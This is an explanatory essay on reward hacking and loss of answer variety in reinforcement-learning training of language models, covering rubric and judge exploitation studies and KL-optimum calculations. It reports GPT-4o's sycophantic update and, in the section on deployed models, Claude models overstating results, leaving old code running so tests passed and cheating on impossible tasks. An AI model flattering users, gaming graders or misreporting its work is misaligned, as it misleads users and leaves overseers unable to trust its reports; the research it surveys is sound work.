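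In the best-known failure of this kind in a public product, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

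OpenAI's first explanation, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This fits the decomposition well, because if the score is approval in the moment, agreeing with the user raises it whether or not the user is right. The behaviour was observed, but the cause is OpenAI's own diagnosis. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training techniques and the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives.

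### A judge with a known bias

Nobody can observe the bias term in ordinary training, so Wang and colleagues built a judge with a known bias. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and HealthBench, which consists of medical conversations. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, graded each response against a rubric to give a "clean" score. It also looked for one of four planted features: certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, or praise by Qwen3-4B for its own answer. The reward was the clean score, plus 0.5 if the judge found the feature.

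Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the step at which the reward had diverged from the clean score and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. By that test, six of the eight runs ended in hacking. The exceptions were the runs for blessings on VerInstruct and formatting on HealthBench. They suspect that the model rarely produced these features there, so training had little to reinforce.

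The starting point varied widely, and they linked it to an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. The ratio compares the odds of finding the feature in successful responses with the odds in unsuccessful ones, so a value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses.

| Training tasks | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
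| VerInstruct | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

The benchmark is IFBench for the first four rows and HealthBench for the rest. Before training, the model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench, so four of the six hacked runs lowered its score.

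Within each set of tasks, the features that accompanied good work took hold earliest. Wang and colleagues suggest that training at first reinforces such a feature along with the good work, which makes the feature common enough to exploit. A confident tone would probably also take hold early, because confident responses tend to be right more often than hesitant ones, though Wang and colleagues didn't plant a bias toward confidence.

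A general benchmark can fail to detect reward hacking. On Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares responses, the self-praising VerInstruct model scored 10.5, while the model trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues think the benchmark's judge may also reward some of the hacked habits.

The experiment shows that a bias in the judge is enough to cause hacking. It is weaker evidence of how fast this happens in practice, because a bonus of 0.5 is large when a clean score above 0.5 already counts as success. However, the biases took hold in the same order with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. The clean score also comes from a judge model that has its own biases.

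### When the judge misapplies the rubric

Ordinary judges make the same kind of mistake even when nobody has planted it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge model marked as met. They trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B.

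For a measure closer to true quality, the researchers had three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) grade the same responses against the same rubrics. This panel was not used in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate. It excludes any false credit that even one panel model accepted, so the true rate of false credits is probably higher.

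| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority, medical / science | 83% / 76% | 92% / 92% |
| Exploitation rate, medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no trend |
| HealthBench score of the medical model | peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then fell | 0.316 at the end, still rising |

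By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, nearly two-thirds of the new credit the model received was wrong according to all three panel members. On HealthBench, this model lost a quarter of its earlier gain by step 450. The exploitation rate rose by the same amount, about 25 points, for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a larger policy didn't help.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits by type of error. In 36 per cent, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit when the response met only some of them, as when a rubric requires advice to stop a drug and call a doctor and the response mentions only the doctor. In 35 per cent, the judge credited something the response did not state. In the remaining 29 per cent, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim.

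The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same. This matters for another common remedy, combining several reward models or judges, because averaging removes only the errors that differ from one judge to the next. If judges of very different strength make the same kinds of errors, averaging them will probably leave many errors in place. Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2024 that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

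Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning sign that takes fewer resources than a panel. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sampled ten responses, and compared the probabilities the policy gave those responses with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without having it in the prompt. In all four main runs, this measure tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, it peaked in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the judge's own score was still at or near its highest when the run ended. A developer could therefore use this measure to decide when to stop training.

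### What the rubric leaves out

Even a perfect reading of the rubric isn't enough if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the same model before training. The panel's three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they didn't.

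When rated without the rubric on a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Overall quality fell less with the stronger judge than with the weak one, by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 on medical prompts and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 on science prompts.

A possible reason is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that a response meets by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9 per cent went to criteria about being correct or leaving things out. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Responses became much longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

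A rubric of this kind gives a model almost no reason to be careful. If the model isn't sure whether a drug interacts with alcohol, it might satisfy a criterion by guessing but can't by saying nothing. Answer keys encourage guessing for the same reason, but with a rubric the model makes dozens of small guesses per response instead of one.

Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between "contains" criteria and falling quality as a correlation. They didn't reweight the rubrics to see whether quality recovered, and they trained only one model in each setting. The comparison without a rubric also depends on judge models, which may favor shorter responses, though that bias wouldn't easily explain the lower marks for factual correctness.

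### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by removing a random share of the criteria at each training step before calculating the reward. They scored all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable.

Randomly leaving out criteria makes the reward for a trick that satisfies one criterion more erratic than the reward for a broadly better answer. Suppose one response leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion independently has a 50 per cent chance of being left out, both responses lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established it as the mechanism.

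In one study, researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, both that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' responses on benchmarks outside the training data. Without dropout, the two scores for the largest model rose together until about step 240 of the medical run. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2 per cent, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. On science, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points. A fixed difference in strictness can't explain these results, because the two scores would then have risen and fallen together.

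This table gives the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. With half the criteria removed, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Peak scores with and without dropout are also close, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain little from dropout. But finding that point takes a better judge, and Sonnet costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, while dropout needs no extra gradings. Each setting had only one training run. Dropping half of the medical criteria brought no gain on the smallest model, and dropping 60 per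 cent made the 8-billion-parameter model slightly worse on medical prompts.

Rubrics often contain several criteria that reward the same thing, which weakens dropout. If three criteria all reward tidy organisation and each has a 50 per cent chance of removal, all three disappear together only one time in eight. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit, which further improved the stronger judge's scores at every model size. By contrast, a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which responses differ most scored 27.0 on the medical benchmark, below the 28.2 of ordinary training. The researchers suggest that this method puts the most pressure on the criteria that the model is learning to game.

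Late in ordinary training, the responses were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists. On science, every response reached the length limit, so the stronger judge's score may have fallen partly because answers were cut off.

### Rubrics for questions with no valid answer

Human experts are too expensive to write a rubric for every training prompt, so developers increasingly have language models do it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such rubrics reward a model for admitting that a question can't be answered. Each of its 169 tasks has a small set of documents and a question that presses for a conclusion the documents don't support.

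One task asks for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, as a single percentage. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. Claude Sonnet nevertheless wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trial existed. An answer that asserted 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents don't support any figure scored 36.

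To test a rubric, Qin and colleagues had Claude Opus write the highest-scoring answer it could, honest or not. Claude Haiku then graded that answer and a fixed honest one. The rubric counted as exploited if Opus's answer scored at least as high as the honest one and also failed a separate check against the task's list of permitted and forbidden claims. Across 150 tasks, the exploitation rate for rubrics from eleven language models ranged from 8 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 26 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini.

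They also picked out 45 tasks that had proved especially hard, on which the models' rubrics were exploitable 36 to 98 per cent of the time. A crude rule that rewarded any decisive answer was exploitable 64 per cent of the time, and seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that did worse. Rubrics based on the lists of permitted claims were never exploitable. This suggests that a rubric can reward an honest "nobody knows", but models writing rubrics without special guidance often fail to allow for that answer.

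The absolute exploitation rates are uncertain because they depend on how the final check is set up. When Qin and colleagues changed only that setup for one model's 45 rubrics, keeping the answers and scores fixed, the rate rose from 33 per cent to 76 per cent with one alternative and 67 per cent with another. The attacker also had instructions to maximise the score, so the benchmark shows which exploits are possible, but not how often a policy in training would find them.

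*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses attacks like these to repair rubrics before training begins. One model writes a response that meets every criterion but contains a serious flaw. In the paper's example, the response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but then places it in Asia, which the rubric doesn't penalise. If a separate judge confirms the flaw, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the flawed response now loses marks and a reviewer confirms that the other valid criteria are intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

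A rubric's accuracy is how often it gives the better of two responses the higher score. Rubrics written directly by a language model were accurate 70.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 per cent for the best rival method and 77.1 per cent for the repaired rubrics. Most of the gain depended on the attacker writing actual responses. When it only described possible flaws, accuracy was 71.7 per cent. Repair barely changed the number of criteria, so the improvement didn't come simply from longer rubrics.

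Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did better in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the best competing method had a slightly higher raw win rate but a lower one after the benchmark corrected for length. This suggests that the repaired rubrics encouraged less padding, though Yang, Zhang and colleagues call it only indirect evidence about reward hacking. They didn't use a stronger judge to track a training run, as the dropout study did. They also relied on models to confirm the rubrics' flaws, so a judge's mistake can end up in the repaired rubric.

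### Habits of deployed models

People outside an AI company can rarely trace a model's habit back to its reward. In one harmless exception, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often from GPT-5.1 onwards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces this habit to the training of ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, during which the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures.

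According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses and 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. Its responses mentioned goblins at nearly 80 times the rate of other responses. The other third of the mentions came from outside the personality, because a feedback loop in training had spread the habit. OpenAI switched the personality off in March 2026 and removed the reward. The claim that the reward caused the habit is fairly strong, because OpenAI could identify the faulty reward and the habit was concentrated where it applied.

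The evidence for what causes overselling is weaker, though the behaviour matters far more. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, the safety researcher Greenblatt describes months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that they often overstated their achievements, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. In one case, he asked the model to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model added the new functions but left the program running on the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. It described the result as an "additive approach".

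He almost never saw a model volunteer that it might have done a poor job. When he asked directly whether it had completed the instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't. The models could evidently recognise the problem but didn't report it, much like the reasoning models in AbstentionBench.

These observations come from one person, Greenblatt, who acknowledges that his use is unusual. He gives the models long, difficult tasks and leaves them to work on their own, which probably makes such failures more common. Some of the failures may also reflect a lack of ability. He thinks the main cause is probably reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check, where graders reward work that looks complete. The rubric experiments make this plausible, since they produce much the same gap between apparent and real quality under controlled conditions. But his explanation is still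 an inference, because he had no access to Anthropic's training and nobody has shown that a particular reward caused the behaviour he describes.

Anthropic's account is more favourable. He quotes its system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model as Anthropic's best-aligned on essentially every dimension the company could measure. He also notes that Mythos Preview still cheated on about 20 per cent of impossible tasks even when clearly told not to, a rate similar to earlier models'.

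Greenblatt tried to limit the problem by having a second model review the work. Together with prompts written for each fault, this fixed about 80 per cent of one problem and 50 per cent of another. Reviewers caught cheating more reliably when he told them what kind to look for. Persuasive write-ups sometimes fooled them, and their judgement seemed somewhat worse on projects that had already used regular reviews to decide what to do next. He suspects the work had by then adapted to what reviewers look for, which would be over-optimisation without further training.

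He estimated about a 70 per cent chance that these particular faults would be greatly reduced within a year. He thought similar faults would very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking an answer is nearly as hard as producing it.

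## Why optimisation narrows the range of answers

Training can narrow a model's range of answers even when the reward has no bias. Suppose a café owner asks for a name for her business. Before training, the model suggests "Copper Kettle" 40 per cent of the time and "The Daily Grind" 60 per cent of the time, and a reward model scores them at 1.0 and 0.9. Dividing one name's probability under the KL-penalised optimum by the other's cancels Z(x) and leaves

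π*(A) / π*(B) = (π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) · exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

With β = 0.02, the exponential is e^5, or about 148. Multiplying by 0.4/0.6 gives odds of about 99 to 1, so the optimal policy produces "Copper Kettle" 99 per cent of the time. Ten requests would almost certainly have produced both names before training, but afterwards "The Daily Grind" has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in ten requests.

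GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when the KL coefficient β is 0.001, the optimum is effectively a single answer. They conclude that the objective causes the loss of variety, whichever algorithm is used.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that a KL penalty prevents this kind of collapse, but only in the sense that every reply keeps a probability above zero. At β = 0.001, that probability is about 6 in 10^44 for "The Daily Grind".

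Changing the direction of the penalty doesn't solve the problem either. The usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), is called reverse KL. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), penalises the model for rarely giving replies that the reference model often gave, so it has a reputation for preserving variety. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the optimum under forward KL also concentrates on one strategy when the gap in reward is large compared with β. In the café example, "Copper Kettle" would get 89 per cent under forward KL, compared with 99 per cent under reverse KL.

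### When several answers earn the same reward

If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential is 1, so at the optimum the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. The rarer answer therefore stays rarer. Suppose the reference model solves a problem correctly by algebra 60 per cent of the time and by geometry 5 per cent, and is wrong the other 35 per cent. A program gives both correct solutions a reward of 1. With a very light penalty, the wrong answers almost disappear. Algebra rises to about 92 per cent and geometry to about 8, so algebra is still twelve times as likely.

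Graded rewards reduce variety more than answer keys do. An answer key gives every right answer the same score, so the optimal model keeps the right answers in the same proportions to each other as before training. A reward model rarely gives two good café names exactly the same score, so the optimal model favours the one with the higher score.

Even with an answer key, little in training keeps a model producing the rarer correct solutions. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) shows that, without a penalty, any distribution over right answers earns the maximum reward, including one that always gives the same answer. A model may also be unable to represent the ideal mixture of answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with tiny models that predict each token only from the one before it, starting from eight random base models. In all eight runs, nearly every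 output became valid while entropy fell towards zero. The tiny model that best covered the target range of outputs produced valid ones only 43 per cent of the time. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) describes the same trade-off more generally, with models that cover every good answer often giving some probability to bad ones.

### Why agreement stops being informative

A simple way to judge a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This works only if the spread of answers reflects the model's uncertainty.

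Suppose a model attributes a patient's rash to one cause in 40 per cent of samples and to another in 60 per cent, and each cause is correct that often. A reward model scores the explanation of the first cause 0.1 higher. With β = 0.02, training moves the first cause to 99 per cent of samples. It is still correct only 40 per cent of the time, so the gap between apparent confidence and accuracy has grown from zero to 59 percentage points. The model has learned nothing new about rashes, but a user who asked ten times would probably get the same cause each time. Rewards computed from the model's own confidence directly favour this agreement.

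### Entropy collapse in mathematics training

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied how this narrowing happens during training with an answer key. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on about 17,000 problems. They then tested it on five sets of mathematics problems, and on coding and instruction-following to see how it performed on tasks outside its training. Researchers call a steep fall in entropy during such a run "entropy collapse".

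Three settings affected the collapse. The first was clipping, which stops GRPO from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion, normally 20 per cent in either direction. A token at 1 per cent can therefore rise to only about 1.2 per cent, while a token at 50 per cent can rise to 60. Raising the upper limit from 20 to 28 per cent let the probabilities of rare tokens rise further and prevented the collapse. Letting probabilities fall by up to 28 per cent made the collapse slightly worse.

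The second was the number of updates made from each batch of responses. After the first update, the remaining responses in the batch come from an older version of the model. Going from one update to four made entropy fall faster. The third was the variety of the training problems. Entropy fell further with fewer problems, and generally with more similar ones, although a model trained on only 616 problems scored about as well as one trained on the full set.

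The table gives average accuracy over 64 responses to each problem and the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Training | Entropy per token | Maths, average | Maths, solved at least once | Other tasks, solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4% | 68.4% | 55.3% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% | 53.2% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 52.5% |
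| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 49.3% |
| Only advantages of zero or more | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% | 52.5% |
| Only advantages of zero or less | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% | 44.3% |

Making four updates per batch raised average accuracy in mathematics by less than a point but lowered the share of problems solved at least once by about three points. The model became slightly more reliable on problems it could already solve but made fewer of the varied attempts that occasionally solved the others.

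The last two rows show the main cause. When a response has a positive advantage, training raises the probability of each token in it and lowers the probability of the alternatives. Common tokens appear in most responses, so they gain most often. A negative advantage pushes down common tokens, which leaves more probability for rare ones. This argument doesn't depend on an answer key, so it should also apply when the advantages come from a reward model or a judge, though Jin, Gao and colleagues trained only on mathematics.

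They also found that calibration worsened as entropy fell. Before training, the model generally gave right responses higher probabilities than wrong ones. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap between them. The researchers then added a small entropy bonus in some runs and a small entropy penalty in another. Overconfidence was greatest with the penalty, lower with ordinary GRPO, and lowest with the larger of the two bonuses. Because they changed entropy deliberately, this is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models. However, the experiment covers only four settings, and they describe the link as a potential correlation.

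Entropy is a poor proxy for quality. In one run, Jin, Gao and colleagues adjusted the bonus to keep entropy near its starting level, and the model's accuracy on competition problems rose further than with ordinary GRPO. But on coding, scores rose as entropy fell. High entropy also doesn't rule out template collapse.

### How small samples lose right answers

The exact optimum keeps equally good answers in proportion, but real training never sees the whole distribution. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, show what this changes. They use "moderate sharpening" for training that makes no right answer less likely, and "over-sharpening" for training that lowers the probability of any right answer. When all right answers earn the same reward, they prove that the KL-penalised optimum produces only moderate sharpening. With a limited number of samples, an update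 instead moves the policy towards

π̂(o) = π_ref(o) · exp(N_o · A_o / (βG)) / Z′

Here o is an answer, A_o is its advantage, G is the number of samples, and N_o is the number of samples that gave that answer. An answer that didn't appear has N_o = 0, so its probability is only divided by Z′, the factor that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a model gives a common right answer 50 per cent of the time, a rare right answer 10 per cent of the time and a wrong answer 40 per cent of the time. Eight samples have a 43 per cent chance of missing the rare answer. If five samples give the common right answer and three give the wrong one, the advantages are 0.77 and −1.29. With β = 1, Z′ is 1.16, and the update's target is 70 per cent for the common answer and 21 per cent for the wrong one. The rare answer's probability would fall from 10 to 8.6 per cent under this target, although the answer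 is right. Fan and colleagues prove that Z′ exceeds 1 whenever every right answer in the sample was more likely than every wrong one, which tends to happen once a model is good at a problem.

A rare answer can regain probability when it is sampled, but it is sampled less often each time it loses probability. Fan and colleagues demonstrated this by showing a simple classifier Persian cats and giving a reward of 1 for either "Cat" or "Persian". In every setting they tried, the classifier eventually settled on one label, and which one depended on chance early in training. Larger groups of samples delayed this but didn't prevent it. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation also slowed it, but the same division caused severe overconfidence in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments on probability forecasts. A developer who drops the division to improve calibration may therefore need another way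 to preserve variety.

The damage can also spread to related problems, because one set of parameters produces all the answers. When Fan and colleagues trained the classifier only on Persians, it became worse at recognising Siamese cats, and it declined faster when the two breeds' features overlapped more.

### Similar answers to open-ended prompts

Most of the evidence so far comes from problems with answer keys, but Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied prompts with many good answers, such as a request for a motto or a metaphor. They selected 100 of these prompts from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 responses to each from every model. To compare two responses, they converted each into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated a similarity score, with a maximum of 1.

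In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a prompt exceeded 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen independently wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When models were asked for a metaphor about time, most responses compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

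Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the problem. Two responses to the same prompt share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ, so 0.8 is less extreme than it looks beside the similarity of about 0.11 between responses to unrelated prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 for pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and 20 to 32 per cent of those pairs scored above 0.8.

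Some of the effect remains. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The preference for rivers is also real. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the 750 metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models, and in 90.2 per cent of the 2,150 from the original study. The weaver group made up only 3.3 per cent of the original responses. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tested.

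Nobody has a good human baseline. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but suspected that language models had written most of the replies.

Neither study compares models before and after reinforcement learning, so neither shows that optimisation made the answers alike. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data and text generated by other models as possible causes. They also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and found that reward models agreed less well with people when the responses were of similar quality. If a reward model scores two equally good replies 0.1 apart, training with a light KL penalty can make the language model give the higher-scoring one almost every time.

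### Typicality bias and Verbalized Sampling

Human raters may also favour common answers before any optimisation begins. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a typicality bias in preference data, where people systematically prefer familiar text, consistent with findings from cognitive psychology. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that raters tend to favour responses to which a base model assigns high probability, even among equally correct ones. A perfectly fitted reward model would reproduce this preference, so collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't remove it.

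The formula for the optimum shows how much a small bias of this sort could matter. Suppose the reward for a reply is its true quality q plus a bonus for familiarity, α log π_ref(y|x). Then

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(x,y)/β)

Two replies of equal quality no longer keep their original proportions. If they start at 60 and 40 per cent, they end at 69 and 31 per cent when α = β, and at 92 and 8 per cent when α is five times β. The shift depends on the strength of the familiarity bias (α) relative to the penalty (β), so even a weak bias is important when the penalty is light.

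Zhang and colleagues' remedy requires no training. The user asks for several jokes instead of one, each with a probability, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The most likely joke can no longer be the whole response. Zhang and colleagues report that this restores some of the lost variety, which would mean that training makes the other answers harder to get without erasing them.

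The stated probabilities may not be the important part of Verbalized Sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a prompt that asks for all the answers. On questions with many valid answers, and with up to 100 responses allowed, the plain request covered 92 per cent of the answers with Llama 8B and 93 per cent with GPT-4o, while the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 89 and 78 per cent. The test measured only how many answers appeared, not whether the stated probabilities were accurate.

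Other wordings also help. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the responses became more varied by most of their measures. Among responses that could be sorted by idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and the rise wasn't statistically significant. The researchers didn't measure the quality of the responses.

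### Changing the updates or the reward

Developers can also try to prevent the narrowing during training. Positive advantages cause most of it, so Jin, Gao and colleagues gave them less weight whenever entropy fell below a target. On mathematics problems, the kind used in training, average accuracy was 45.7 per cent, compared with 45.0 for GRPO using four updates per batch, and the share of problems solved at least once was 73.2 per cent, compared with 71.3. On other kinds of problem, the method did worse than GRPO, with average accuracy of 19.4 per cent compared with 21.1, and 50.0 per cent of problems solved at least once compared with 52.5.

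Fan and colleagues instead multiplied the advantage of each right response by the number of wrong responses in its group. In a group of eight, a single right response gets seven times its usual weight, but if seven are right, each keeps its usual weight. This shifts training towards problems that the model rarely solves. Compared with GRPO, it raised Qwen3-14B's average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks from 69.7 to 71.2 per cent, and the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts from 76.4 to 78.8 per cent. Gains were similar for the two smaller models they tested. They reported the best of many checkpoints for every method, so all these scores are probably somewhat high.

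They got further gains from a second network that tracks which responses the model has already produced and steers sampling away from them. Generating responses this way took about five times as much compute, and they treat the second network as optional.

A heavier KL penalty is simpler, but its effect on how many problems the model solves depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared such penalties with replay, which repeatedly trains the model on different verified solutions it found earlier. On a task called PantryPlan, a penalty of β = 0.3 gave a diversity score of 0.93, against 0.56 for replay, and the model solved slightly more problems within eight attempts. On another task, MathIR, the same penalty again gave more diversity, 0.10 against 0.04, but the model solved only 21 per cent of problems, against 82 per cent with replay. A strong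 penalty keeps the model close to the reference model, so it helps only when the reference model's answers are already varied and reasonably good.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward. Under the KL-penalised objective, two replies become equally likely when r + β log π_ref is the same for both. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), raises the reward of good but rare replies until this holds. In the earlier example, the algebraic solution was twelve times as likely as the geometric one. With β = 0.02, adding 0.02 × log 12, or about 0.05, to the geometric solution's reward makes the two equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. The method needs a reliable way to tell which replies are good, because it also raises the reward of any bad reply that passes the test.

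Another approach divides the reward for an outcome by the outcome's current probability, which increases the reward for rare outcomes. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards, so the café names would have probabilities of 53 and 47 per cent. Fan and colleagues tried a similar division on whole responses and found that it made training unstable, because the probabilities of long texts vary enormously. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists further options, such as rewarding novelty and surprise alongside usefulness, or keeping rare, high-quality responses in the training data.

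### Training a model to give several answers at once

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) avoid competition between good answers by putting them in the same response. They trained Qwen3-8B to think through several possibilities in one chain of thought and then list a fixed number of different answers. The reward is the number of correct answers in the list, so a second good answer adds to the score. In another version, the model also states a confidence for each answer, and the reward subtracts the average Brier score. For a feverish patient who was coughing blood, one response listed tuberculosis at 40 per cent and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30 per cent each.

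The results below are for medical cases in which several diagnoses can fit the symptoms. The coverage score reflects how many answers in each set of three were right.

| Method | Coverage | Share of answers that differ | Tokens used | First answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for one answer, sampled three times | 0.62 | 62% | 1,191 | 50% |
| Trained for one answer, prompted for three | 0.67 | 99% | 695 | 42% |
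| Trained for three answers | 0.79 | 100% | 677 | 42% |

Prompting alone produced nearly all the variety, much as it did for coffee jokes and metaphors. Training then made more of the varied answers correct. However, the first answer was correct less often than a single answer from the ordinary model, which matters if the user reads only one.

This drawback didn't appear on the other two tasks. On questions with some of the evidence removed, the first answer was right 19 per cent of the time under both kinds of training, while coverage rose from 0.17 to 0.27. On short programming problems, first-answer accuracy rose from 29 to 49 per cent with less than half the tokens. The method needs training data with known right answers, so it is better suited to tasks like listing possible diagnoses than to tasks like writing a wedding toast.

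### When narrowing is useful

If a question has one right answer, a model that gives it every time is better than one that gives it half the time. Puri and colleagues accept that narrowing is generally not a problem on such benchmarks, and Fan and colleagues regard moderate sharpening as beneficial. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL for mathematics, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful.

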